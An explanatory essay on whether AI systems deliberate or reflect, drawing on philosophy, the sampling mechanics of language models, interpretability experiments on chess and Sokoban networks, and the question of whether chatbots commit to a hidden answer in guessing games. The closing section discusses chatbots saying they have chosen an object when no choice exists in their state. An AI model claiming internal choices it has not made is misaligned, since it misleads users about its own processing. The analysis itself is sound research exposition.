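# Whether AI Systems Can Deliberate or Reflect

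## What deliberation and reflection are, and how a language model produces text

Deliberating means representing alternatives and choosing among them because of how they compare. Reflecting means monitoring one's own thinking and letting what one finds change it. Philosophers have written about both since antiquity, nearly always with people in mind, and psychologists study reflection under the name of metacognition. People now use both words when discussing artificial intelligence, especially large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models produce text that reads like a person weighing a decision or catching a mistake. Whether the model did any weighing or catching in producing that text is a separate question, which concerns what the system does, not whether it feels anything.

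A doctoral student with job offers from the University of Chicago and Swarthmore, a small college in Pennsylvania, might describe both to a chatbot and ask which to accept. The reply starts with "on the one hand", mentions Chicago's salary and library, turns to Swarthmore's students, and ends by recommending Swarthmore. If a human adviser had written this, she would assume he had weighed the two jobs. A chatbot could have produced the same words in several ways. It may have represented both jobs and recommended Swarthmore because of how they compared. Or the recommendation may have followed from a single cue, such as her naming Swarthmore last, and the reply may include pros and cons only because advice of this kind usually does.

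In *The Role of Language in Intelligence*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1994) raised the same difficulty about animals. A child could copy a weaverbird's nest by picking the same pieces of grass and weaving them in the same order. Films of the two would look alike, but the processes in their brains might have very little in common. Dennett's remedy was to introduce something abnormal and observe the response. When an experimenter named Wilsson played beavers the sound of running water through loudspeakers, they plastered the loudspeakers with mud, a behavior nobody could have discovered by looking at a dam.

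### Deliberation

Aristotle, in *Nicomachean Ethics*, held that people deliberate about things in their power. They do not deliberate about the solstices, the diagonal of a square, or finding treasure by chance, and no Spartan deliberates about the best constitution for the Scythians. They also do not deliberate about the past, because it cannot be changed. Deliberation works backwards from an end. A doctor takes for granted that he is to heal and asks by what means. If several means would work, he looks for the easiest and best, then asks how to bring that about, and so on until he reaches something he can do now. If he runs into an impossibility, he gives up the search.

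On this account, the student deliberates about the job, while the chatbot, if it deliberates at all, deliberates about what to write, because only that is in its power. Its goal comes from outside, from its training and the student's request. That does not by itself count against its deliberating, since Aristotle's doctor does not deliberate about his goal either.

Later philosophers asked what a deliberator must take for granted about the options. Peter van Inwagen claimed that nobody can deliberate about an act without believing it possible to perform it, and *Closing the door on the belief in ability thesis* calls this the best-known claim of its kind. In *Deliberation and the Presumption of Open Alternatives*, Kapitan (1986) examined what "possible" might mean here. In his example, a hiker at a fork in the path assumes that he would follow either branch if, and only if, he chose to. Kapitan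 called this the presumption of efficacy and showed that it is not enough. Nadia, for example, believes that she would eat chocolate ice cream if she chose it, but also that her dislike of the taste and her fear of a rash will keep her from choosing it. Chocolate is therefore not an open option for her. So Kapitan added a presumption of contingency: as far as the deliberator can tell from her own beliefs, nothing settles whether she will perform the act.

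Some philosophers, including Richard Taylor and van Inwagen, think this is too weak. They hold that a deliberator must believe that nothing has yet determined her act, so a determinist contradicts herself whenever she deliberates. Caruso (2020), in *On the Compatibility of Rational Deliberation and Determinism*, replied that he had deliberated that morning about what to wear while believing that prior causes determined what he would put on. The hard case for him is van Inwagen's room with two doors. A man in the room knows that one door is locked but doesn't know which. For all he knows, either door could be the way out, yet it seems that he cannot deliberate about which one to leave by. Caruso, following Derk Pereboom, explained that the man lacks a belief in the efficacy of his deliberation. The man cannot believe of each door that he would go through it if he judged it best, whereas Caruso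 could believe that he would wear whichever shirt he judged best.

The two sides disagree about what a deliberator can consistently believe, but neither claims that determinism, if true, would stop people from deliberating. So the fact that a chatbot runs on deterministic arithmetic, apart from a random draw at each word, is no objection to saying that it deliberates. Part of the openness condition also applies to machines, whether or not they have beliefs. When the machine starts comparing options, the result must not already have been settled by something else, and each option must be one that would become the output if it came out best.

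Pereboom's own definition of deliberation, which Caruso adopts, is more permissive. It defines deliberation as an active mental process aimed at figuring out what to do from among incompatible alternatives, and this process "can (but need not)" include weighing reasons. That may be enough for people, whose mental lives are not in doubt, but it gives researchers too little to look for in machines. It would be hard to rule out a program that outputs one of two answers whenever someone types an either-or question.

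Dennett explains how a creature could compare actions it has not yet taken by describing four kinds of imaginary creature, each more capable than the last. Darwinian creatures improve only through natural selection. Skinnerian creatures, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, try out actions in the world and repeat those that bring a reward, which works well unless an early mistake kills them. Popperian creatures, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, first try out actions in an inner environment and reject the bad ones there. Gregorian creatures add tools from their culture, especially words, to that inner environment.

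The inner environment must hold a good deal of information about the outer one, arranged so that actions that succeed in it would mostly succeed in the world. It need not be a replica, and in Dennett's example, a little hot stove in the head does not have to burn a little finger. *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution* (Godfrey-Smith, 2018) describes this inner testing as "offline" and treats the categories as nested, so a creature higher in the tower can still learn by the methods of the lower floors. It also discusses how hard it is to tell forms of learning apart by watching. An animal that repeats a rewarded act may have learned that the act brings food, or only that the experience of performing it predicts food.

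A modelled alternative is an option that a system represents before acting, together with something about its consequences or merits. Popperian creatures differ from merely Skinnerian ones in having modelled alternatives. The difference matters for chatbots because developers train them partly by rewarding good replies. Sound advice about which job to take could result from past rewards alone, without the network trying out any options before it replied. To count as Popperian, the network would have to represent taking each job, and something about how that would turn out, before recommending one.

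Chance can play a part in deliberation by affecting which considerations come to mind. In his 1978 essay *On Giving Libertarians What They Say They Want*, Dennett imagined a student, Jones, who has a week to choose between jobs at Chicago and Swarthmore. She thinks about salary, students, colleagues, teaching load and location. Considerations A to F occur to her, and she picks Swarthmore because of them. After she has phoned to accept, she thinks of G and realises that it would have led her to choose Chicago. Dennett proposed that decisions may work in two stages. A partly random generator produces considerations, and judgement then discards the irrelevant ones and weighs the rest. Nobody could have predicted whether Jones would think of G in time, but either decision would have had an intelligible rationale.

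Libertarians about free will hold that it requires some events without determining causes, and Dennett showed them where in a decision such events might occur. He thought it would be "insane" to want them at the end, where a coin flip would overrule the best available course after deliberation had found it. Chance in carrying out a decision is harmless but pointless, as when a shopper's hand goes at random to one of several hundred identical cans of soup. Chance is useful before the weighing, when it can select some considerations so that a hurried person doesn't have to canvass everything she believes. But Dennett added that this selection only has to be patternless, which a deterministic process like a computer's random number generator can achieve. What the person had for breakfast could settle which considerations occur to her as well as an undetermined event in her brain could.

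### Reflection

Jones also makes decisions about her own deliberation. She decides to stop looking for further considerations, or to ignore some line of inquiry. She has begun to reflect, because these decisions are about her own thinking. Dennett thought that such decisions may contribute more to people's sense of freedom than the final choice does.

Psychologists have a simple model of this. Nelson and Narens (1990), writing about how people keep track of their own memory, split cognition into an object level, where the ordinary work happens, and a meta-level. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level to the meta-level, and control is the flow back. A student revising for an exam is monitoring when she notices that she does not yet know the dates, and exercising control when she goes over them again. The entry on metacognition in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science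 adds that the meta-level contains a model, or running simulation, of the object level.

People can monitor their reasoning without correcting it, and correct it without monitoring it. They notice that they are reasoning badly and carry on, and a teacher can make a pupil rework a sum that the pupil had no doubts about. Monitoring can also go wrong, because it relies on cues such as how easily an answer comes to mind. Answers that come easily are often correct, and people in a hurry take that ease as a sign that they are right.

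Some philosophers think reflection involves more than correcting errors. In *The Sources of Normativity*, Korsgaard (1992) says that a person can turn her attention to her own mental activity and question it. When she has a powerful impulse to act or to believe something, she can step back so that it no longer dominates her, ask whether it is really a reason, and then endorse or reject it. The commentary *Universality and the Reflective Self* points out that beliefs, acts and intentions call for such a decision, but not everything people find in themselves does. Nobody can decide whether to be mortal, for example. Harry Frankfurt made a related distinction in 1971. According to *Agents and Philosophy*, an online survey, he thought that persons differ from other agents in having desires about their desires. For example, a smoker may want a cigarette and also want to stop wanting it.

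Reflection is hard to test for because it can end in endorsement. If the student examines her attraction to Swarthmore and endorses it, she does exactly what she would have done without reflecting. An unchanged answer therefore doesn't prove that no reflection took place. A changed answer is only weak evidence of reflection, since a second attempt can differ from the first by chance. The mark of her reflection is that she would have reconsidered if she had found that the attraction was only the memory of a sunny campus visit.

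### From activations to words

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Millière and Buckner (2026) describe the rest of the process in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. The network turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. At each layer, an attention mechanism adds information from other tokens to each token's list, in proportion to their relevance. For example, in "The student chose the class because it was easy", the list for "it" can pick up information about "class". One run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and the numbers inside the network during the run are called activations. The pass produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. After "To be or not to", "be" will probably get the highest probability. The program adds one token to the text and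 runs the network again on the longer text, repeating this until the reply is complete.

The step from activations to probabilities uses a formula, the softmax. The network gives each token *i* a score *z*ᵢ, which can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax then gives the token the probability

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

The exponential makes every score positive, and dividing by the sum over all tokens *j* makes the results add up to 1. *T* is the temperature, a setting outside the network that controls how even the probabilities are.

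Suppose the chatbot's reply has reached the words "I would take the job at", and only three tokens could come next: "Swarthmore", "Chicago" and "whichever" (as in "whichever has the better library"). Their scores are 1.79, 1.10 and 0. With *T* at 1, the exponentials are about 6, 3 and 1, which sum to 10, so the probabilities are about 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Setting *T* to 0.5 sharpens them to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and setting it to 2 flattens them to about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19.

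Sampling comes next. The program draws a random number between 0 and 1. With the temperature at 1, it adds "Swarthmore" if the number is below 0.6, "Chicago" if it lies between 0.6 and 0.9, and "whichever" if it is higher. In a thousand runs from the same starting text, about 600 would continue with Swarthmore. (A program can also skip the draw and always take the most probable token.)

Probabilities of 0.6 for "Swarthmore" and 0.3 for "Chicago" do not show that the model judged Swarthmore the better job. A program could store ten old letters of advice that each contain the words "I would take the job at", followed by "Swarthmore" in six, "Chicago" in three and "whichever" in one. It could count these and return 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 without containing any information about salaries or students. A second program could estimate how well each job would suit this student, set its scores accordingly,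 and arrive at the same three numbers. Only the second program would have compared the jobs, but no one could tell from the probabilities alone which program produced them.

The softmax is a comparison in a thin sense, since raising one token's score lowers the probability of all the others. But it compares scores for tokens, and it would treat a comma and a semicolon the same way. The tokens need not stand for different options. After "You should", the candidates "accept", "take" and "choose" might have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and all lead to the same job, in which case the draw is like picking among Dennett's soup cans. Deliberation also doesn't require the probability to be spread over several tokens. A system that had compared the jobs carefully might put 0.999 on "Swarthmore". Millière and Buckner report a related worry from Keeling and Street, who argue that we can't reliably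 infer a degree of belief in what a string of tokens means from the string's probability.

Dennett's two stages also suggest that the role of a random draw depends on where it falls in the reply. A draw between "Swarthmore" and "Chicago" in the last sentence looks like the coin flip he ruled out, which is one reason to deny that sampling by itself is choosing. An earlier draw, between "salary" and "colleagues", could serve as his generator. The sampled word stays in the text and every later forward pass takes it as input, but it becomes a consideration only if something later in the process weighs it.

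### Training, and looking inside

A network trained only to predict text continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training. They train it further on sample requests with good replies, then adjust it to favor the kinds of replies that people ranked higher. They also train the most advanced models to write out reasoning before answering, though it remains to be shown in each case that this written reasoning produces the answer.

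Some critics argue that a language model cannot reason or choose because it is trained only to predict tokens. Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy. Post-training optimises the network for things other than prediction, and a training objective does not fully describe what the trained system does. Similarly, natural selection favours whatever leaves more offspring, but that fact does not explain how the lens of an eye works. Neither the training objective nor the text a model produces is enough to establish whether the model deliberates, so researchers have to examine the trained network.

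Researchers can begin by decoding a model's activations. They train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from the activations whether, say, the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it. To find out whether it does, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes. A good model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", although the nearest noun is singular. Millière and Buckner cite a 2022 experiment in which Lasri and colleagues erased the information about grammatical number from a model's activations and found that its verbs agreed less well with their subjects.

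Steering is an intervention that adds a pattern to a model's activations, whereas Lasri and colleagues erased one. Researchers first find a pattern *v* that stands for something, often by averaging the activations over one set of texts and subtracting the average over a contrasting set. During a forward pass, they then replace the activations *h* at some layer with *h* + *αv*, where *α* sets the strength, and compare the model's output with its output without steering.

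In the job-offer example, an experimenter might add a pattern *v* that stands for a high salary at Chicago. If the recommendation shifts to Chicago, the pattern has an effect, but perhaps only because it favours the word "Chicago". A better experiment repeats the intervention after the student has told the chatbot that she does not care about money. The pattern should now make little difference if it works through a comparison of the jobs' merits, but should work as well as before if it merely promotes a word. The experimenter would also add random patterns of the same strength, because a large enough change to the activations will change almost any output.

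A successful intervention can show that a network represents its situation without showing that it considers alternatives. Researchers trained a small network, Othello-GPT, only on transcripts of moves in the board game Othello. Probes could recover the state of the board from its activations. When the researchers edited those activations to flip a square, the network's predicted moves changed to fit the altered position. So the network represents the board and uses that representation to predict moves. Yet Millière and Buckner see no evidence that it plays out possible sequences of moves to find a good one, and later work suggests that it relies on many local rules of thumb.

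### Four questions

Four questions follow from these accounts, and one can put them to any system, from a chess program to a person:

1. Does the system represent two or more options before anything fixes the output?
2. Does it represent anything about their consequences or merits?
3. Does a comparison of the options cause the outcome, as shown by intervention?
4. Can the result of a check change what follows?

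A system deliberates if it represents options and their merits, and its output depends on how they compare. Checking is part of reflection when the system checks its own processing. A system can do one without the other. For example, a program that recalculates its own sums and corrects a wrong total has a little of the structure of reflection, even though it had no options to compare.

Several philosophers would not consider four positive answers enough. Aristotle defined choice as deliberate desire and denied it to children and animals. In *Transforming Agency* (2024), Xabier Barandiaran and Lola Almendros argue that an autonomous agent must generate its own norms and goals, and that a language model does not. *Agents and Philosophy* presents commitment as central to Michael Bratman's theory, in which an intention is part of a plan and constrains what the person deliberates about later.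 A chatbot that recommends Swarthmore on Monday and Chicago on Tuesday, given the same facts, does not show this kind of commitment.

Others require understanding. John Searle imagined a person who understands no Chinese, sitting in a closed room and answering Chinese messages by looking up rules for manipulating the symbols. He concluded that following formal rules never amounts to understanding, however good the answers. Functionalists reply that a state's causal role makes it a mental state, so a system with the right inner organisation could have mental states. Paul Boghossian holds that a reasoner makes an inference only if they take the premises to justify the conclusion. Millière and Buckner note that many philosophers and cognitive scientists find such accounts over-intellectualised, because they would exclude much unconscious reasoning and the reasoning of animals.

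Another possible requirement is consciousness. Andrea Lavazza wrote that a rational choice seems to imply conscious consideration of the reasons for it. Dennett disagreed, and held that processes spread across the brain, none of them a person, can implement a rational choice. Commitment is fairly easy to test by asking the same system again later and seeing whether its earlier decision still constrains it. But there is no agreed test for consciousness, in machines or in animals, so a definition of deliberation that required it would leave every case undecided.

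## Game programs that search: choosing among modelled alternatives

We know without a probe that an ordinary chess program compares moves, because its programmers wrote the comparison into the code. AlphaZero, which DeepMind built in 2017, is especially useful to examine with the four questions because it learned for itself how to judge a position. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero started from random play in chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), given only the rules. After training, it played 100 games of chess against Stockfish, a champion program, and lost none.

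### How AlphaZero picks a move

AlphaZero consists of a neural network and a search procedure. For any position, the network returns a probability for each move, called the prior, and a single number, the value, which estimates the result of the game. The search uses both to build a tree. The position on the board is the root, and the branches are possible continuations. The tree grows by one simulation at a time:

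1. Starting at the root, the program selects a move, then a reply for the opponent, and so on until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree.
2. It works out that position from the rules of the game. The network supplies a value for it, and priors for the moves available there.
3. The program carries the value back up the path and averages it into the record of every move that led there.

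After 800 simulations, it plays the move it has visited most often.

The selection in step 1 follows a formula, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, give for a successor program that kept AlphaZero's constants. In each position, the program selects the move *a* with the highest score, where

score(*a*) = *Q*(*a*) + *c* · *P*(*a*) · √*N* / (1 + *N*(*a*))

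*Q*(*a*) is the average value the search has found so far through move *a*, and *P*(*a*) is the move's prior. *N*(*a*) counts the visits to *a*, and *N* counts the visits to all the moves from that position. The factor *c* starts at 1.25 and rises only to 1.29 after 800 visits. Everything after the plus sign is an exploration bonus, which is large for a move with a high prior and few visits and shrinks as the move is visited more.

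Suppose White has three legal moves. The network gives a prior of 0.5 to taking a pawn with the queen, 0.4 to a rook move and 0.1 to a pawn push. Values run from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win, and an untried move has a *Q* of 0. Before the first simulation *N* is 0, so all three scores are 0, and we can assume the program breaks the tie by taking the highest prior. It tries the queen capture, and the network gives the resulting position a value of 0.6. The capture now scores 0.6 + 1.25 × 0.5 × √1 / 2 = 0.91. The rook move scores 1.25 × 0.4 × √1 / 1 = 0.50, so the second simulation goes through the capture again. It continues one move deeper, to a knight move by Black that traps the queen, and returns a value of 0.1. The capture's average falls to 0.35 and its score to 0.64. The rook move's score rises to 0.71, because *N* has grown and the move is still untried. The third simulation goes to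 the rook move and returns 0.7.

| Simulation | Move tried | Value returned | Capture's score afterwards | Rook move's score | Pawn push's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Queen capture | 0.6 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 2 | Queen capture | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.18 |
| 3 | Rook move | 0.7 | 0.71 | 1.13 | 0.22 |

At this point the capture still has two visits and the rook move has one, so a program that stopped here would play the capture. If the rook move keeps returning about 0.7, it will also get the fourth and fifth simulations and lead by three visits to two. Visits are a more reliable guide than averages because a single overly high evaluation can give a barely examined move a high average, but a move has to keep scoring well to collect hundreds of visits.

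For AlphaZero, the answer to all four questions is yes. All three moves are in the tree before the program settles on one, and each move it has tried has a record of how well it turned out. The comparison causes the outcome, since if the second value had been 0.6 instead of 0.1, the capture would have scored 0.89 and the third simulation would have gone to it instead of the rook move. Looking at Black's reply, which amounts to a check on the initial evaluation, changed what the program did next.

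The priors come from training, in which the network learned to favour the moves that earlier searches had favoured. They resemble the habits of Dennett's Skinnerian creatures. The search makes AlphaZero Popperian as well, since it can discard a bad capture in the tree before playing it. The priors also let the search examine fewer positions. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions per second and Stockfish about 70 million, and Silver and colleagues explained that AlphaZero made up the difference by concentrating on the most promising lines.

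The search even shows a trace of reflection. A visit count describes the search rather than the chess position, and the program uses it to choose where to search next, which fits Nelson and Narens's description of monitoring and control. But unlike Jones, AlphaZero cannot decide that it has thought enough. Its operators fix the number of simulations or the time per move, so an obvious recapture gets as much search as a risky sacrifice.

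### Searching with a learned model

AlphaZero's inner environment is exact because its programmers gave it the rules. Its successor, MuZero, had to learn its own, which Schrittwieser and colleagues built from three functions. The first turns the board position into a hidden state, which is a block of numbers. The second takes a hidden state and an imagined move and predicts the next hidden state and any points the move would score. The third computes a prior and a value from a hidden state. MuZero then runs the same kind of search as AlphaZero, but through hidden states instead of board positions.

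MuZero was trained only to predict moves, values and points. Its hidden states did not have to match the board, or even contain enough information to reconstruct it. Below the root of the tree, the search can also try illegal moves, though the network soon learns to give them almost no probability. MuZero still matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. This supports Dennett's point that an inner environment need not be a replica of the outer one.

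The quality of the model limits what deliberation can achieve. In Go, MuZero matched a program that had the true rules, even when it searched for 100 times longer than in training. In Atari video games, its scores stopped improving at around 100 simulations per move, which Schrittwieser and colleagues tentatively attributed to a less accurate model. It also played these games well with a single simulation, when it relied only on the priors. They suggested that the network had already internalised the benefits of search. That could mean that it had stored the conclusions of past searches as habits, or that it had learned to look ahead to some extent within a forward pass. The scores are consistent with either explanation.

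### Look-ahead in a chess network without search

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is a chess engine of the same type as AlphaZero. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela's network without its search. The network chooses each move in one forward pass, yet it reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. Its architecture resembles a language model's, with the 64 squares of the board in place of tokens. Each square has its own activations, so researchers can change what the network represents at one square without changing the others.

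"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" uses about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and the third move, White's rook to h4, is mate. A network that simply favoured knights on g6 could also have solved this puzzle. But if Leela played the knight move because of the mate, its choice should depend on information in the activations at h4.

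Jenner and colleagues tested this with activation patching. For each puzzle, they made a corrupted position by changing a small detail, such as adding or removing a piece. They picked changes that greatly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's, so that detecting the difference was likely to require look-ahead. They then ran Leela on the original position, but at one layer they replaced the activations at one square with those from the corrupted run. They measured the fall in the log odds of the correct move, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is its probability. Patching the square of the third move in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a move from 50% to 13%. The corrupted square and the square of the first move obviously matter too, so they excluded both. Patching the most damaging of the remaining 61 squares in each puzzle lowered the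 log odds by only 0.55 on average.

A much smaller intervention supported the same conclusion. In many puzzles, one of Leela's attention heads (the parts that move information between squares) carries information from the square of the third move to the square of the first. Setting the single number that controls this transfer to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 numbers together had a far smaller effect. A probe could also identify the square of the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy, but only the interventions showed that the network's representation of the future move helps to cause the present one.

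Jenner and colleagues found look-ahead along one line, but did not test whether Leela compares several. Cruz (2025) tested this in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, using 609 puzzles in which the network was split about evenly between two first moves, A and B. Patching the square of the third move in line B often raised the odds of playing A, and vice versa. This is partly arithmetic, because the probabilities must add up to 1, so whatever lowers B's odds raises A's. But the arithmetic does not explain why B lost support when the patch damaged its continuation, two moves after the choice. The score of each first move therefore depends on where that move leads, and the network gives more probability to the move with the higher score.

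Cruz also found signs that Leela represents the fifth move and even, faintly, the seventh, but thought the experiments could not settle whether this was true planning or sophisticated pattern matching. The answers to the four questions depend on which patterns the network matches. A network that reacted only to patterns in the current position would have no modelled alternatives, but the patching results are evidence against Leela working this way. If Leela recognises patterns in two continuations and chooses by comparing them, it deliberates, regardless of how it learned to do so.

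Later work found that Leela can look ahead correctly and still play the wrong move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, fed the activations from each layer straight to the output stage to see which move the network would have chosen had it stopped there. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which some intermediate layer preferred the winning move but the final layer did not. The patching and probing experiments gave much the same results on these puzzles as on the solved ones, so look-ahead had not failed. In 87% of the unsolved puzzles, the winning line involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead.

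In 97% of the puzzles, Leela's network gave a better value to the position after the winning move than to the position after the move it chose, which suggests that it hadn't considered the sacrifice and judged it too risky. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the cause was a general preference for safe play, which makes sense in most games and takes over in the last layers. When they steered the network at layer 13 with a pattern that reduced the weight it gave to fending off the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong. Steering with random patterns worked much less well.

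The full engine, with search on, also solves these puzzles given enough simulations. The sacrifice starts with a low prior, like the rook move in the worked example, but once a simulation reaches the resulting position, its high value leads the search to visit it more often. The network alone has no later step that could correct its last layer. The third question therefore needs a separate answer for each decision, not one for the whole network, because a comparison can be present and affect the probabilities without determining which move the network plays.

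### Plans in Sokoban networks

Leela's network learned from the results of searches, so its look-ahead might be a compressed copy of a procedure that people designed. A type of network called DRC had no search to copy when it learned the puzzle game Sokoban, because it learned from rewards alone. The player has to push four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. Boxes cannot be pulled, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. DRC runs through its layers several times before each move and carries activations over from one move to the next.

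In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) set three conditions for planning, which are close to the first three questions. A system has to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when it acts. The researchers trained probes to predict, from the network's activations at each square, whether a box would later leave that square and in which direction, and likewise for the player's steps. When drawn as arrows on the board, these predictions formed routes that grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until they joined. In some levels, a direct route appeared first, and a longer one replaced it when the direct route turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the network stand still for five steps at the start, its plans became more accurate.

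To test whether the plans guided the moves, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long one. Without intervention, the network took the short route. They then added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares of the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction to the start of the long one. When they did this in the third layer, the player took the long route in 98.8% of levels, and in a second set of levels it pushed a box along the long route in 80.6%. With patterns from untrained probes, the figures were 27.8% and 4.1%. In the examples they inspected, the arrows also shifted to the long route, which suggests that the intervention changed the plan, not just the next step.

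*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of how a DRC network builds and selects its plans. Part of the network's memory consists of grids the size of the board, called path channels. Each channel stands for a direction, and a high number at a square means that a box there will go that way. Erasing the contents of the 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing those of the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a route and delete it, so another can replace it.

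The researchers also found where the network chooses between routes. In one level, a box could reach its target equally well by going down then right, or right then down. Both routes were active at first, but the channels for different directions inhibit one another, and within two steps the slightly stronger route had suppressed the other. When they cut the connections between the two channels, both routes stayed active. This is unusually direct evidence of a comparison, because it shows where in the network the comparison occurs and what happens without it.

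It is less clear that the network compares the routes' merits. The strength of a route in the path channels does not depend on its length, even though the network lost 0.1 points for every step in training, which ought to have taught it to value short routes. Short routes usually win because they connect the box to the target sooner and then suppress the alternatives, and Taufeeque and colleagues used this fact to make the network take the longer of two paths. The choice therefore depends more on which route connects first than on a comparison of merits. But the network does represent whether a route gets the box to the target, which is the route's most important consequence, so the answer to the second question is a qualified yes.

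In one respect these networks come closer to Jones than AlphaZero does. Taufeeque and colleagues earlier found that a DRC network often pauses for a few steps before acting, and that its plan changes faster during the pause. It has learned to spend more time planning before it commits to a move. A network can also keep planning after it starts to move. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) reports that a two-layer network started with less complete plans than a four-layer one but caught up over the next few moves.

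Rats also pause at a fork in a maze, often looking down one arm and then the other, which psychologists call vicarious trial and error. *The neural substrates of deliberative decision making* describes how Johnson and Redish recorded from place cells in the hippocampus, each of which normally fires when the animal is in a particular spot. They could calculate a position from which cells were firing, and *The hippocampus and exploration* explains that they did this for moments when the rat was at the fork but cells fired outside their usual spots. The calculated position ran ahead down the alternative routes while the rat was still at the fork. Like a probe, this method shows only what the cells represent, and the alternation may have a simpler cause. *Decoding Medial Entorhinal Cortical Dynamics Produces Planning‐Like Alternations in Hippocampal theta Sequences* reports a simulation of a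 neighbouring brain region that sweeps left and right regardless of the maze's shape, and the same kind of decoding again appeared to show the two arms in turn. Intervention gives firmer evidence that the hippocampus matters to the choice. *Navigational strategy dictates hippocampal representation of space in an everyday memory task* reports that inhibiting the hippocampus before the animals set off led to more wrong choices, but only in those trained to navigate as if by a map. This does not show that they were comparing routes.

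### Choosing means and questioning ends

A sceptic could accept all of these results and still say that AlphaZero only calculates, because it did not choose winning as its goal and cannot evaluate whether that goal is worth pursuing.

AlphaZero deliberates about means when it compares the queen capture with the rook move, and where its end came from makes no difference to that. If the source of an end mattered, Aristotle's doctor would not count as deliberating either. Aristotle also says in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that deliberation and calculation are the same thing.

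The sceptic is right about ends, though. Silver and colleagues scored a win as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, and every value in AlphaZero's tree is an estimate of that score. The program can give up its queen or other material if doing so improves the expected result, but it cannot set aside the aim of getting the best result. A father playing chess with his six-year-old daughter sees a mate in two but plays something else because he would rather she enjoyed the game. He has asked whether winning is a good reason for the move, as Korsgaard's account of reflection requires, and decided that in this game it is not. AlphaZero cannot consider that question, because its tree contains only moves and its values measure only results.

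A programmer could add the daughter's enjoyment to the score, and the same search would then find moves that kept the game close. But the programmer, not the program, would have questioned the original goal. Letting the program choose between scoring rules would not obviously help, because it would need a further standard to compare them, and it could not question that standard. People may face the same regress, and philosophers disagree about whether and how they escape it.

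A system can also acquire ends that its designers did not intend, without any reflection. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that the values guiding their Sokoban network leave out the cost of each step, which was part of the reward that trained it. Leela's preference for safety similarly persists in positions where Sandmann and colleagues found that the training procedure would have favoured the sacrifice. Both preferences are by-products of training. The networks act on them, but nothing in the experiments suggests that either network represents its preference as something it could keep or drop.

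## The guessing game: has a chatbot chosen anything before it speaks?

AlphaZero's search tree records which moves it examined before it played one, but a chatbot leaves no such record, although it will readily say it has made a choice. In twenty questions, a user asks the chatbot to think of an object without naming it. The chatbot replies that it has one in mind, answers yes-or-no questions, and then says what the object was. A person who honestly said the same things would have picked an object at the start.

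Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argued that the chatbot need not have picked anything. Suppose it has said that the object is alive, smaller than a cat and found in gardens, and then reveals that it was a hedgehog. Many chatbots let the user regenerate the last reply from the same conversation. This time the object may be a frog, which also fits the earlier answers. If the chatbot had settled on a hedgehog at the start, it should have named the hedgehog both times. They concluded that the model makes up each answer as it goes along, keeping it consistent with the answers so far.

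The argument works because a language model's activations depend only on its fixed weights and the text so far. Two runs with the same text up to the last question are in the same state when that question arrives, and they differ afterwards only because of random sampling. So nothing inside the model can have made "hedgehog" the true answer in one run and "frog" in the other. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) uses the term "deferred commitment" for the mistake of treating the later answer as a report of an earlier choice.

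The argument rules out only a choice that exists in one run but not in another with the same text. A model could still lean towards hedgehogs from the first turn, or represent a hedgehog in every run and sometimes name something else at the end. In one experiment, researchers read a silently chosen sport from a model's activations and swapped it for another. We also learn little from regenerating an answer that never changes, since the model may have settled on it at the start or may arrive at it afresh each time.

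### Adding up the yeses

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, ran another test, in which the chatbot never has to reveal a number. The user asks the model to think of a whole number from 1 to 10, and the model says that it has. The user then asks whether the number is a particular one, such as 7. The researchers asked each of 17 models all ten such questions, 200 times each, and counted how often each model said yes. They used a fresh copy of the conversation every time.

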